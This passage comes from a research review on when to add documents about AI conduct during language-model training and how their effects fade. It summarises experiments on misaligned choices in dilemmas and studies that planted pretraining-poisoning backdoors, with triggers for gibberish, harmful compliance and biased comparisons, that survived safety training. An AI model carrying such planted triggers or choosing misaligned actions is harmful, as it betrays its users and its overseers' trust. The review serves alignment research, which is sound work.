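| Aligned, throughout | 4.2 | 15.6 | 7.3 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 2.3 | 20.4 | 12.6 |
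| Aligned, continued pretraining | 2.8 | 11.9 | 12.4 |

Continued pretraining now came first without a system prompt, and placing documents throughout training came first with each of the three system prompts. Midtraining alone came last again, although with the HHH prompt it was only 0.2 points behind continued pretraining. Its weakness after post-training is therefore the most consistent result of the placement study, and it remains unexplained. It is still unclear whether placing documents throughout training is better than continued pretraining.

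A December 2025 draft by Tice and colleagues gives another reason not to read much into gaps of ten points. In that draft, a model trained on the filtered corpus, with aligned documents only in midtraining, picked the misaligned action 35% of the time after post-training. In the later version, the rate is 20.4%. The researchers had generated new documents in the meantime, but the control's rate also fell, from 46% to 35%, even though it had trained on no such documents. Changes elsewhere in the pipeline or the test thus moved the results about as much as placement did.

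One reader of the draft asked whether the results depended on the order of the data or on its content. He proposed training an ordinary pretrained model on the same documents before post-training, and thought there was a 50% chance that the effect would persist just as well. The continued-pretraining model was trained in nearly this way, and its results suggest that content matters more than order, at least on this test.

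### Early documents about misbehaving AI systems

Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout was less misaligned than the one trained on them only in midtraining, both before and after post-training. After post-training, it was also less misaligned than the control, while the midtraining-only model was more misaligned than the control.

With aligned documents, too, the model trained on them in pretraining had a lower misalignment rate after post-training than the model trained on them only in midtraining. The difference was 11 points for aligned documents and about 18 for misaligned ones. Early training on documents about AI systems facing a moral choice was thus associated with a lower misalignment rate, whether the systems in them chose well or badly.

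Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. Li and colleagues proposed the same for toxic text. If this is right, part of the advantage of early aligned documents may come from familiarity with the subject rather than from the good examples in them. The examples still mattered, since aligned documents throughout training gave a rate of 13.2%, compared with 26.9% for misaligned ones.

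The results could also reflect chance variation between pretraining runs. The control and the late models shared a pretraining run, and if it happened to produce an unusually misaligned model, both models with documents throughout would look better by comparison. The filtered corpus suggests that this isn't the full explanation, because its late models came from a different pretraining run and aligned documents throughout still beat midtraining alone by about 5 points. However, no one has repeated the misaligned half of the experiment on that corpus, and that half contains the larger difference.

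### Starting safety text after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam and colleagues varied when they added the safety texts of Maini and colleagues to pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, adding the texts at the beginning, after 20% of the run, after 60%, or never. Before the texts were added, each model trained only on pages that a classifier had judged safe, so the "never" model trained entirely on filtered text rather than the raw web.

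Some of the models also trained on unsafe pages marked with Maini and colleagues' warning tag, which makes safety-aware decoding possible. Under ordinary decoding, the program picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones. Under safety-aware decoding, it keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half after which the model assigns the highest probability to the warning tag coming next.

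| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, safety-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Base model completing harmful passages | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning with safety examples | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Attack strings optimised against each model | little difference | 20% or 60% |

The best starting point therefore depends on how the developer will use the model, and it is not sharply defined even for a single test. For ordinary decoding after the mathematics fine-tuning, the paper favors a start between 20% and 60% in its abstract, 20% in its main text, and 0% or 20% in the caption of the relevant graph. The finding that training on safe pages alone gave the least safe base model under ordinary decoding is clearer and agrees with what Maini and colleagues found.

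Sam and colleagues offer hypotheses for both patterns. A model that has already learned language and general knowledge may be able to fit safety lessons into what it knows, which would make them harder to remove through later fine-tuning. A model trained on the same lessons from the very beginning may learn only shallow rules. Safety-aware decoding, however, relies on accurate predictions of the warning tag, and a model gets more practice at these if it sees the tags from the start. In support of this, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations were best at telling safe from unsafe pages when safety training had started early, especially with tags.

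The later starts also left fewer tokens for the safety mixture, with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing itself must matter because more safety text did not consistently make models safer.

A start at 20% might beat a start at 0% simply because it leaves out a fifth of the safety text, so the comparison is weaker evidence that timing matters than it looks. An intermediate amount of text can be best even when its timing is irrelevant, as Li and colleagues found with toxic posts and Maini and colleagues with warning tags. To rule out an effect of amount, an experimenter could start at 0% with the safety text diluted by a fifth, so that both models trained on the same total amount of it. The error bands on the attack rates reflect repeated sampling from each model, so they don't measure how much the results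 would change if someone repeated the pretraining.

Delaying the safety text did not improve general ability. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% when the text started at 0% of training, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with no safety text. On a trivia test, a start at 0% gave 12.7% and a start at 60% gave 5.8%, probably because the rewritten pages keep facts that a model restricted to safe pages never sees. Models that started early also refused slightly fewer harmless requests under ordinary decoding. These results give no evidence that introducing this kind of text early harms a model's general ability.

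### Replications in larger models

Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining to test different placements of value text, so most work from 2026 uses only late placement. The midtraining studies that *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reviews add their documents between pretraining and post-training.

The closest replication, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), has the same limitation. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained it on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents (about 340 million tokens) without mixing in other text. They trained a second copy on the same number of misaligned documents and a third on neither set. All three then went through reasoning post-training that included no safety examples.

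The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. All three chose the aligned action much more often than the smaller models had. On seven tests of conversation, which covered deception and compliance with OpenAI's published rules among other things, the aligned and misaligned documents mostly had similar effects, and models trained on either kind did at least as well as the untouched model. The three models showed no consistent difference on tests in which they acted as agents.

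OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have helped by making the subject of AI alignment more prominent to the model. Tice and colleagues' early misaligned documents seemed to have a similar effect. The two results come from different points in training and different tests, so they support the idea only loosely. OpenAI also lists earlier insertion as future work, since the effects might then last better through reinforcement learning.

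Geodesic Research, the organisation behind Tice and colleagues' study, has also become more cautious. It now writes that alignment pretraining is not a universal solution once a model goes through the post-training companies use in production. It is working on base models whose good tendencies would survive long reinforcement learning.

Placement results are easy to misquote when the training stage is left out. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their documents about animals after pretraining. They cite Tice and colleagues as finding that text near the end of training is somewhat less effective, and infer that their own results may be a lower bound on the effect the same documents could have if mixed into pretraining. The post-trained rates support that inference, but the base-model rates contradict it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also note that recency may instead have inflated their results.

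Late placement may also suit some kinds of text better than others. Tice and colleagues' late documents greatly changed choices in two-option dilemmas, while Minder and colleagues' late comments did not improve such choices. The documents describe dilemmas much like those in the test, whereas the comments respond to ordinary web pages. Late training may be enough for a model to reproduce a familiar kind of choice, but the model may need longer training to apply a general outlook to a new kind. No experiment has yet tested this by placing both kinds of text at the same points in training.

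### The missing early-only model

In the experiments by Korbak, Tice, Sam and their colleagues, every model that trained on labels, value text or safety text kept training on it until the end of the base training being compared. The experiments therefore compare starting times and can't show what happens when a developer adds value text early and then stops, which is what most people take "early placement" to mean. Even the model that trained on aligned documents throughout received 500 million fresh tokens of them in midtraining, enough to have a large effect on their own.

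An informative version of the missing experiment would be cheap. Tice and colleagues tested their models at the end of pretraining, before any midtraining, so they had a checkpoint that had trained on 5 billion tokens of aligned documents. Someone could put that checkpoint through the control's midtraining, which has no added documents, and then through the usual post-training. Three repetitions with different seeds would cost roughly $10,000, plus the cost of post-training.

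If the resulting model picked the misaligned action about 13% of the time, the early documents would be responsible for most of the lasting effect. A rate near the control's 35% would mean that they had little lasting effect unless the model kept training on such documents. The comparison with the midtraining-only model would still be uneven, because the model with early documents would have trained on ten times as many. Matching the amounts would require a new pretraining run with only 500 million tokens of documents, all near the beginning.

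## Forgetting: what it is and how it is measured

A model forgets when later training makes it lose something it had learned. To show this, researchers need to measure the model once when the value text has just taken effect and again after more training. A single bad score at the end of a run is not enough to show forgetting, because it could have other causes. Other text may have kept the lesson weak all along, which is dilution. The model may have learned the lesson only for situations like those in the documents, which is a failure to generalise. Or the lesson may still be in the parameters without affecting behavior, which is suppression.

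### Two models with the same bad answer

Suppose a developer trains two models on stories in which an AI system admits its mistakes to its operator. Right afterwards, both models admit a mistake in 90% of test scenarios. After a long stretch of training on other text, both do so in 50%. In Model A, the later updates have overwritten what the stories taught, and it is now no different from a model that never trained on them. Model B retains what the stories taught, but its recent data was full of assistants who end every task by reporting success, and that pattern now determines what it writes.

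The test doesn't distinguish between these models, but Model A has to be trained on the value text again, in something like the original amount, while for Model B a line in the system prompt or a few examples may be enough. If the original training had taught something harmful, Model B would be more worrying, because a little prompting or fine-tuning could bring the harmful behavior back.

Three kinds of test can separate them. Each needs a control that had the same later training but never trained on the stories.

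The test that needs the least compute is prompting. A researcher reminds both models of the lesson, for example by describing them as assistants that own up to errors, and checks whether Model B improves more than the control. The control is needed because a capable model can follow such a description without having been taught the lesson.

Another test is the speed of relearning. If a model needs n examples to get back to 90%, and the control needs n₀ examples to get there for the first time, the saving is

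S = 1 − n / n₀

S should be near 0 for Model A and near 1 for Model B. The retraining examples should cover only some situations, such as bookkeeping errors, and the test should use others, such as wrong medical advice. Otherwise the retraining may teach the model the test answers.

Finally, a researcher can probe the model's activations by recording them while it reads scenarios and training a simple classifier to predict from them whether the AI system in the text is hiding an error. If the classifier works better on Model B than on the control, that is evidence that Model B retains something from the stories. This is the weakest of the three tests, because a model may represent a distinction without acting on it. In Sam and colleagues' experiments, for example, the models whose activations gave the best classifiers often behaved less safely than others under ordinary decoding.

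| State of the lesson | Score just after the value text | Score after later training | With a reminder in the prompt | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | high | low | same as control | as slow as control |
| Suppressed | high | low | better than control | faster than control |
| Diluted | low | low | slightly better than control | slightly faster than control |
| Not generalised | high only in familiar situations | still high only there | depends on the situation | depends on the situation |

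In Tice and colleagues' placement experiment, a prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless was tested after post-training. It lowered the misalignment rate by about 10 points in the model with aligned documents only in midtraining, but by only about 1 point in the control. Part of what post-training seemed to have removed was therefore probably still there, although each model was trained only once.

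### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that when a model gets worse at an old task after training on a new one, it has often lost its "task alignment" but kept the underlying knowledge. The paper calls this spurious forgetting. Task alignment here means the model's ability to apply what it knows in the way a particular task requires, not its agreement with human values. In controlled experiments on synthetic data, the first few optimisation steps on a new task were enough to disrupt task alignment. Freezing the bottom layers, so that new training could change only the upper ones, substantially reduced the forgetting in four settings.

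*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) claims that task alignment depends mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, and that fine-tuning the output layers alone can restore it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites evidence that a different prompt can also restore lost capabilities, and concludes more generally that accuracy at a single point in training cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. When the paper appeared in October 2026, it was still unknown what hides the knowledge and whether more training on the new data could reveal it again.

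In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) taught BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, 23 kinds of fact in repeated cycles, one kind at a time. Sometimes a model's recall of one kind, such as people's citizenship, collapsed and then recovered at the next step, even though that step taught something unrelated. The model must have retained the facts through the collapse, since it had not been taught them again. Most collapses came just after the model had trained on facts with very few possible answers, such as continents, and they became rarer when each step mixed several kinds of fact.

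Finding that training has suppressed something rather than erased it is less reassuring for values than for facts. A model that can still describe what an honest AI system would do, but no longer does it, has lost the behavior the developer wanted. Suppressed behavior will take little training to restore, but the developer can't assume the model is safe to use before then.

### Forgetting curves before 2025

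The main measurements of how fast models forget during pretraining date from 2022 to 2024. They cover exact wording and isolated facts in models that are small by current standards, so they are dated, but they show the basic pattern of forgetting.

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) paused models' training on a corpus of about 103 million tokens, trained them once on a held-out batch, and then resumed training on the corpus. They tracked how often a model's top prediction for the next token in that batch was correct. This accuracy fell quickly, then more slowly, and levelled off at a floor that was higher in larger models. In a model with 125 million parameters, the floor was almost the same whether the batch came during the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass through the corpus. Repeating the batch before resuming normal training raised the floor by roughly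 a percentage point, and spacing out the repetitions made hardly any difference.

Part of that floor reflects general prediction ability rather than memory. The batch came from the same source as the training corpus, so a model could predict many of its tokens correctly without having trained on the batch. Larger models predict such text better, which may explain some of the floor's rise with model size.

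Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, avoided this problem by using invented facts and subtracting what the model would have guessed anyway. GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars. The researchers added these passages to the training data of OLMo, an open model, and resumed pretraining from checkpoints that had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Some passages appeared once, some appeared ten times in identical wording, and others appeared in ten different wordings, with 100 steps between appearances. The model then trained on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

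Let ℓ(t) be the log-probability the model gives to the key words of a fact, t steps or tokens after its peak following the last encounter. The fraction of the gain that remains is

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Each encounter raised ℓ at once, and ordinary training then wore the gain away. Plotted against the logarithm of t, R fell in a nearly straight line:

R(t) ≈ a · log₁₀(τ / t)

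Here a is the fraction of the peak gain that is lost with every tenfold increase in t, and τ is the point at which none of the gain remains. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, which is accurate for the probability itself. The gain falls steeply at first and then very gradually, since the drop from 100 steps to 1,000 is no larger than the drop from 10 to 100.

The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, with reworded passages. The researchers tested the original sentences, paraphrases of them, and conclusions that required combining several statements. They also repeated the experiment with batches one-sixteenth the size.

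| Test | a, normal batch | τ, normal batch | a, small batch | τ, small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.21 | 234 billion tokens | 0.31 | 2.8 billion tokens |
| Paraphrase | 0.23 | 87 billion tokens | 0.32 | 2.5 billion tokens |
| Combined statements | 0.15 | 759 billion tokens | 0.26 | 1.9 billion tokens |

Repeating text verbatim produced a larger immediate gain than rewording it, but the model usually forgot the repeated text faster, and the two gains were about equal by the end of the measurements. This favors varied value text over copies of a few good documents, though the difference in a was modest and did not appear in every condition.

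Much of the large effect of batch size measured in tokens arises because a small batch means sixteen times as many gradient steps for the same amount of text. τ for the paraphrase test fell by a factor of 35 in tokens, but by a little over two in steps, from about 20,800 to 9,400. The researchers also kept the learning rate the same and reset the optimiser in the small-batch runs, so batch size may not explain all of the remaining difference. Later stages that take many steps on little text could still cause more forgetting than their token counts suggest.

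### How often a lesson must recur

If a model completely forgets a fact before seeing it again, it has to learn the fact from scratch each time, however long it trains. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between encounters that avoids this the learnability threshold, and suggest that it explains why models are bad at obscure facts.

In the paraphrase test, a = 0.23 and τ = 87 billion tokens. A fact that comes up again after a billion tokens has therefore kept 0.23 × log₁₀(87), or about 45%, of its gain. After 10 billion tokens it has kept about 22%, and after 87 billion, none. Tice and colleagues' pretraining and midtraining together contained about 2,800 documents for each of their scenarios, or one every 195 million tokens, which is far below the threshold. If the same documents were scattered through 15 trillion tokens, each scenario would come up about every 5.3 billion tokens,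 and about 28% of the gain would remain each time.

The value of τ is uncertain, however. The measurements stopped after 1,500 steps, about 6 billion tokens, so the estimate of 87 billion is a fourteenfold extrapolation. For reworded passages, estimates range from 87 billion tokens to over a trillion across checkpoints and tests. If there is a floor like the one Tirumala and colleagues found, the line would also bend before it reaches zero.

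The curve may nonetheless help explain why some experiments find that the number of documents matters and others find that their share of the corpus does. This explanation assumes that the gains from separate documents add up and each fades along the same line. In a run shorter than τ, every document still contributes something at the end, so the total depends mainly on the number of documents. In a run many times longer than τ, only documents from the last stretch still contribute, so the total depends on how densely they occur there. Souly and colleagues' corpora of 6 to 260 billion tokens were below or within the range of these estimates for τ, while a 15-trillion-token run is far longer than any of them. If value text behaved like these facts, 250 documents could be enough in Souly and colleagues' runs and far too few in a current one.

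Repeating a text at short enough intervals is also not sufficient for a model to learn it. In Gu and colleagues' longest run, a small model was trained on each biography about once every 170 million tokens but learned almost none of them, apparently because it had no spare capacity.

A similar fraction works for values. If m is the misalignment rate of the model with value text and m_c that of the control, the share of the lead that survives a further t tokens of training is

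R_v(t) = (m_c(t) − m(t)) / (m_c(0) − m(0))

The logarithmic curve for facts suggests testing after 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. Four evenly spaced tests would reveal much less, because most of them would fall where the curve changes little.

### Why late checkpoints may forget more

A model's age can affect what further training does to it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for the reason in the feed-forward networks, the parts of a language model that researchers often treat as its store of facts. Each one outputs a weighted sum of stored vectors:

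FFN(x) = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_m v_m

The input x determines the coefficients c. Kim and colleagues averaged the size of each coefficient over a sample of text, converted the averages in each layer into shares p_i that add up to 1, and computed

H = − Σ_layers Σ_i p_i log p_i

H, the knowledge entropy, is high when many vectors contribute and low when a few contribute most of the total. Training changes a vector in proportion to its coefficient, so when H is low, new training mostly changes the vectors that existing knowledge already depends on.

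H fell steadily during OLMo's pretraining. Kim and colleagues then trained checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter version on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, mixed with the invented passages from Chang and colleagues' study. The table shows how much the models improved on the invented facts and how much of their average score on six general tests they lost.

| Pretraining steps completed | Gain at rate 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Loss at rate 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Gain at rate 10⁻⁴ | Loss at rate 10⁻⁴ |
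|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 25.2% | 10.5% | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| 369,000 | 24.8% | 12.9% | 23.0% | 3.2% |
| 554,000 | 21.4% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 4.6% |
| 738,000 | 18.8% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 7.3% |

At the higher learning rate, the oldest checkpoint learned the least and forgot the most. At the lower rate, the checkpoints learned nearly the same amount, but the oldest still forgot three times as much as the youngest.

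The correlation between entropy (H) and forgetting was −0.96, but anything that declines steadily during pretraining would correlate with forgetting. An intervention provides better evidence. When the researchers strengthened the least active half of the vectors in the final checkpoint, the model generally learned more and forgot less, and weakening those vectors made both worse. The strengthened model still did not match a younger checkpoint with similar entropy, so entropy is at most part of the cause.

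The effect of age looked smaller when Chang and colleagues trained all their checkpoints at the same constant learning rate. Between the youngest checkpoint and the oldest, *a* rose by at most about a fifth for original sentences and paraphrases, and it fell for combined statements. However, Chang and colleagues continued training on the original corpus, whereas Kim and colleagues switched to specialised text. Kim and colleagues' higher learning rate was also a bigger jump for the final checkpoint, whose rate had already decayed. Midtraining often combines a switch to specialised text with a jump in learning rate. The learning rate looks like the easier of the two to adjust for a developer who wants to protect values learned in pretraining, since cutting it to a quarter reduced the final checkpoint's losses from 19.5% to 7.3% without reducing what it learned.

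### When the usual measures miss forgetting

A researcher who tracks only average loss may see no forgetting. In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on about 13 billion tokens from one general corpus and then on about 49 billion from another. Perplexity on the first corpus kept improving during training on the second. Most of any text consists of common words and familiar constructions, and the second corpus trained the model further on these.

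Liao and colleagues then tested what the model could recall about named entities (particular people, places and organisations). For the first measure, they gave the model 32 tokens ending in a name and counted how many of the next 32 it reproduced. For the second, they gave it the 32 tokens before a name and checked whether the name appeared in its continuation. Both scores dropped clearly when the corpus changed and recovered only slowly. They had picked entities that were common in the first corpus and rare in the second, so the results show that such losses occur but not how common they are.

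Tests of value text could miss forgetting in the same way. A model could keep a low loss on held-out stories about honest AI systems because it still writes fluent stories, even if it would no longer act honestly itself.

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some earlier data into later training. Liao and colleagues tried it within a single run, replaying a random selection of earlier samples every 100 steps. In the version that performed best overall, the model trained on each replayed batch five times, which added 5% to the training compute. For comparison, they also trained a model directly on the test samples and tested it immediately.

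| Method | Perplexity on samples with entities (lower is better) | Names recalled, per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 26.03 | 5.27 |
| Random replay, one pass | 25.79 | 5.50 |
| Random replay, five passes | 25.40 | 5.45 |
| Replay of samples similar to the current batch | 27.95 | 4.59 |
| Training directly on the test samples | 23.74 | 14.46 |

Random replay recovered only about 2% of the possible improvement in recalling names, and choosing samples by similarity made things worse. The models without replay also had slightly less training, which could account for some of the gain. In a separate experiment on difficult samples, returning to them every 1,000 steps for five passes worked better than a single burst of 100 passes. Tirumala and colleagues found almost no benefit from spacing, but they measured retention after the repetitions had ended, while Liao and colleagues measured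 it during them, so regular repetition may help mainly while it continues.

Replaying a random sample of the corpus would do very little to preserve a value. If value text makes up 0.1% of the original corpus and replay makes up 1% of later training, value text makes up 0.001% of that later training. A developer would have to select the value text for replay, which amounts to spreading it throughout the run. This would take little extra work because the documents already exist.

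### From facts to values

Chang and colleagues' facts about Mars were unusual because no other text repeated or contradicted them. Other text usually repeats or contradicts values, so the forgetting curve for values could be flatter or steeper.

Text that nobody wrote to teach a value can still reinforce it. Ordinary writing is full of people who admit mistakes, keep promises and warn others of danger. If value text has taught a model to connect AI systems with such conduct, later stories about honest people may maintain that connection. In this respect a value is more like the common patterns in Liao and colleagues' experiment, which the model kept getting better at after the corpus changed, than like the names. In most of Chang and colleagues' conditions, the ability to combine statements also faded more slowly than memory for the sentences, and a value has more in common with that ability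 than with a sentence. The connection to AI systems is the weak point in this argument, because text about honest people might strengthen what a model knows about honesty without changing its own conduct.

Training on related text can also cause forgetting. Cao and colleagues found that models forgot more of what they had learned about countries' official languages when they were next trained on facts about people's native and working languages than when they were next trained on facts about occupations and record labels. Fiction in which machines turn on their makers could interfere in the same way with what a model has learned from value text about AI systems, because it has the same characters and settings but the opposite ending.

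The way researchers test values adds a complication. On a question with two options, the model picks the honest one when

M = log P(honest) − log P(dishonest)

is above zero. Forgetting can shrink M for a long time without changing a single answer, and a little more training may then change many of them. A flat misalignment rate is therefore weak evidence that a value is stable. Researchers who record M as well as the choice would see the decline earlier, and it costs them nothing extra.

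The content of the later text probably matters more than its length. A rule about reporting data leaks through a procedure with an invented name should fade much as the facts about Mars did, since no other text mentions the procedure. A willingness to admit ordinary mistakes should last longer. A willingness to be replaced by a newer model should fade fastest, because much science fiction contradicts it. A researcher could check this by training two copies of a model on the same value text and then on equal amounts of later text, with stories about AI systems left in for one copy and filtered out for the other.

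## Whether value effects survive later training without value text

The training that follows value text can be further training on general text, post-training, or both. Little general text concerns how an AI system should behave, whereas post-training directly trains that behavior, so a value might survive one and not the other.

### More general text

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they added value text early in pretraining, stopped adding it, and then tracked its effect through a long stretch of general text. Souly and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a planted trigger, which slowly lost its effect during clean training, but ordinary text neither supports nor contradicts a trigger.

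The closest test on values seems to be by Minder and colleagues, who trained their models further on chemistry text. The models' value scores fell, even though chemistry texts contain little about ethics and so should contradict little of what the models had learned about values. Models that had trained on value comments from the start of pretraining still scored higher than the others, and replay restored most of the loss. The result supports placing value text early, but it comes from one narrow subject. A sudden switch to specialised text may disturb a model more than further training on a broad mixture would. However, a broad mixture also contains stories about treacherous machines, which could contradict the value text more directly than chemistry does.

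In the same study, the advantage of early comments over late ones was larger in the longer pretraining run. On a test of how often a model picks a risky action, the advantage was about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. If the effect of early comments faded with further training, the advantage should have been smaller in the longer run. But comments appeared in about a tenth of all documents throughout pretraining, so the model was never trained for long without them. The larger model may also have learned more from each comment.

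A change of training stage can alter the effect of value text even when the text continues. In the clearest case, Tice and colleagues included misaligned documents throughout a model's training, and the model became less misaligned early in midtraining even though the share of those documents had not changed.

The learning rate also rose at that point, from 0.000012 to a peak of 0.000225, nearly twentyfold. The longest passage the model could process at once grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, and the corpus now included better web text and multiple-choice questions. The jump in the learning rate could have damaged what the model had learned, but forgetting alone does not explain the result. The midtraining-only model started from a checkpoint trained without any of these documents, saw the same ones in midtraining, and reached a misalignment rate of 67%, against 51% for the model with documents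 throughout. If midtraining had only erased the effect of the earlier documents, the two models should have had similar rates. Either early exposure made the later documents less effective, or the two pretraining runs happened to produce different models.

In the missing experiment, a change in the misalignment rate after value text stops could come from a new learning rate or a new corpus. Researchers would therefore need a comparison model trained with the same new learning rate or corpus, but with value text still in the mix.

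### Planted behaviors after post-training

Researchers have more often tested whether effects survive post-training, starting with behaviors that an attacker might plant. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiments, they scattered text teaching one of four unwanted behaviors at random through the corpus, where it made up 0.1% of the total. They then gave every model ordinary fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety, without any of the planted text.

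Three of the behaviors depended on a trigger, after which the model was supposed to produce gibberish, repeat its prompt, or comply with a harmful request. In the fourth, which had no trigger, the model learned to recommend one product over its rival or to get a factual comparison wrong, such as whether Texas is larger than California.

After post-training, the planted text still measurably caused gibberish, repetition and biased comparisons, but not compliance with harmful requests. The gibberish persisted even when the planted text made up only 0.001% of the corpus, or about a million tokens.

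The safety data trained most directly against compliance with harmful requests, so the loss of that behavior fits the idea that the content of later training matters more than its length. Another possible reason, which Zhang and colleagues suggest, is that their models were too weak to learn the behavior in the first place, since they often wrote incoherent text after the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that safety training failed to remove planted triggers, but they had planted theirs in a concentrated fine-tuning stage after pretraining.

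The biased comparisons are the most like a value because they affect every user who asks. They also persisted even though ordinary text contradicts the false ones. The training text contained about a million tokens for each of the 100 comparisons, if the researchers divided it evenly, which is a lot for such small lessons. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents came to about two million tokens for each scenario. However, a preference between two printers is much simpler than honesty. The test also used new questions about the same pairs of products and facts, so it could not show whether the bias had spread to other pairs.

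Zhang and colleagues counted a behavior as persistent if, after post-training, it differed measurably from the behavior of a model trained without the planted text. Most of the behaviors were hard to measure before post-training, because the planted text imitated conversations and a base model does not reliably hold one. The results therefore show which behaviors were still detectable after post-training, but not how much post-training reduced them.

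### Values after ordinary fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues measured values before and after post-training. The models trained on aligned documents kept between about half and four fifths of their lead over the control when the prompts were comparable. The post-trained models were then trained on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and their misalignment rates generally did not change.

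A logarithmic forgetting curve would also predict this result, so it offers only limited reassurance. The assistants had already been through about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning. On the curve that Chang and colleagues measured for paraphrased facts, going from 4 billion to 4.7 billion tokens would erase less than 2% of the original gain. The models had also already been trained on the multiple-choice questions, in both midtraining and post-training. A harder test would use ten times as much later training, on unfamiliar material.

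How well a value survives may also depend on whether post-training connects it to the assistant, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding. The model must learn in post-training to answer users in the voice of the comments. For their main results, they used 300,000 conversations with answers written by a language model that followed the same constitution as the comments, again with first-person reflections. The benefits of the comments shrank when they kept the questions but used the original answers from public datasets.

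In most of Minder and colleagues' experiments, post-training also contains value text, so the results don't show whether value effects survive training without it. The comparison between early and late comments is still fair, since all models were trained on the same conversations. But a developer who adds comments to pretraining and then fine-tunes on a standard dataset without value text should expect a smaller effect than in the main results. A smaller effect need not mean that the model has forgotten the value text, since it may still be able to write in the imagined assistant's voice without using that voice to answer users.

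### Documents about animal welfare

Brazilek and Tidmarsh reported the steepest loss. They trained one copy of the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on about 3,000 documents linking AI assistants with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions and answers about animal welfare. They then fine-tuned both on conventional instruction data unrelated to animals.

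Their test has 26 questions, such as how a city should relocate a colony of foxes. A language model judges each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply, including whether the answer considers the animals' interests and whether it offers less harmful alternatives. The score is the average across criteria.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Difference (points) |
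|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

After 5,000 examples, the model trained on documents had lost its advantage over the question-and-answer model. Its score had fallen by 24.6 points overall, while the question-and-answer model's had risen by 11.3. Between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, both scores rose, and the gap closed because the question-and-answer model improved faster.

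It is odd that training on unrelated text would make a model more considerate of animals, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the structure of the two instruction datasets is responsible. The answers about animals averaged only 74 tokens, which leaves little room for the considerations that the judge rewards, so longer answers alone might have raised the score. The other model's score may have fallen partly because the conventional data taught it to answer more briefly than its long institutional documents had. General skill at answering questions clearly affects scores on this test, since 5,000 unrelated examples raised the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%.

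The initial gap of 36 points is also hard to interpret. The model trained on documents learned from all 5.12 million tokens, while the model trained on conversations learned only from the assistant's answers, about 0.19 million tokens. Because of this 27-fold difference in value text, the gap does not show that documents teach values better than conversations do.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also make a more informative comparison, with a model that never trained on animal text. They trained another copy of the model on documents about urban density, made in the same way as the animal documents, and then on the same 5,000 unrelated examples. It scored 44.8%, against 55.7% for a model trained on 2,700 animal documents. So about 11 points of the value's effect remained when the documents' advantage over questions and answers had disappeared. The animal-trained model also kept a significant lead on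 a separate test of compassion towards people.

This helps explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. The abstract states that the advantage disappears after 5,000 examples, while the list of contributions claims effects that survive conventional fine-tuning, and the conclusion describes documents as more robust than instruction data. The abstract and the list can both be right if they refer to different comparisons, since the lead over the question-and-answer model disappeared but some of the lead over the urban-density model survived. The conclusion is harder to defend, because the model trained on documents lost much more of its initial score than the question-and-answer model did. It still scored slightly higher at 2,500 examples, but by 5,000 there was no significant difference.

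The size of the surviving effect is uncertain despite the small error bars. Brazilek and Tidmarsh asked each question 30 times and report a standard error of about 0.3 points, which reflects how much one model's answers vary but not how much results vary between training runs. Two animal-trained models made in nearly the same way scored 52.2% and 55.7%, a difference of 3.5 points. The 11-point lead is larger than that, but it comes from a single pair of models.

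All the training used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix:

W = W₀ + (α / r) · B · A

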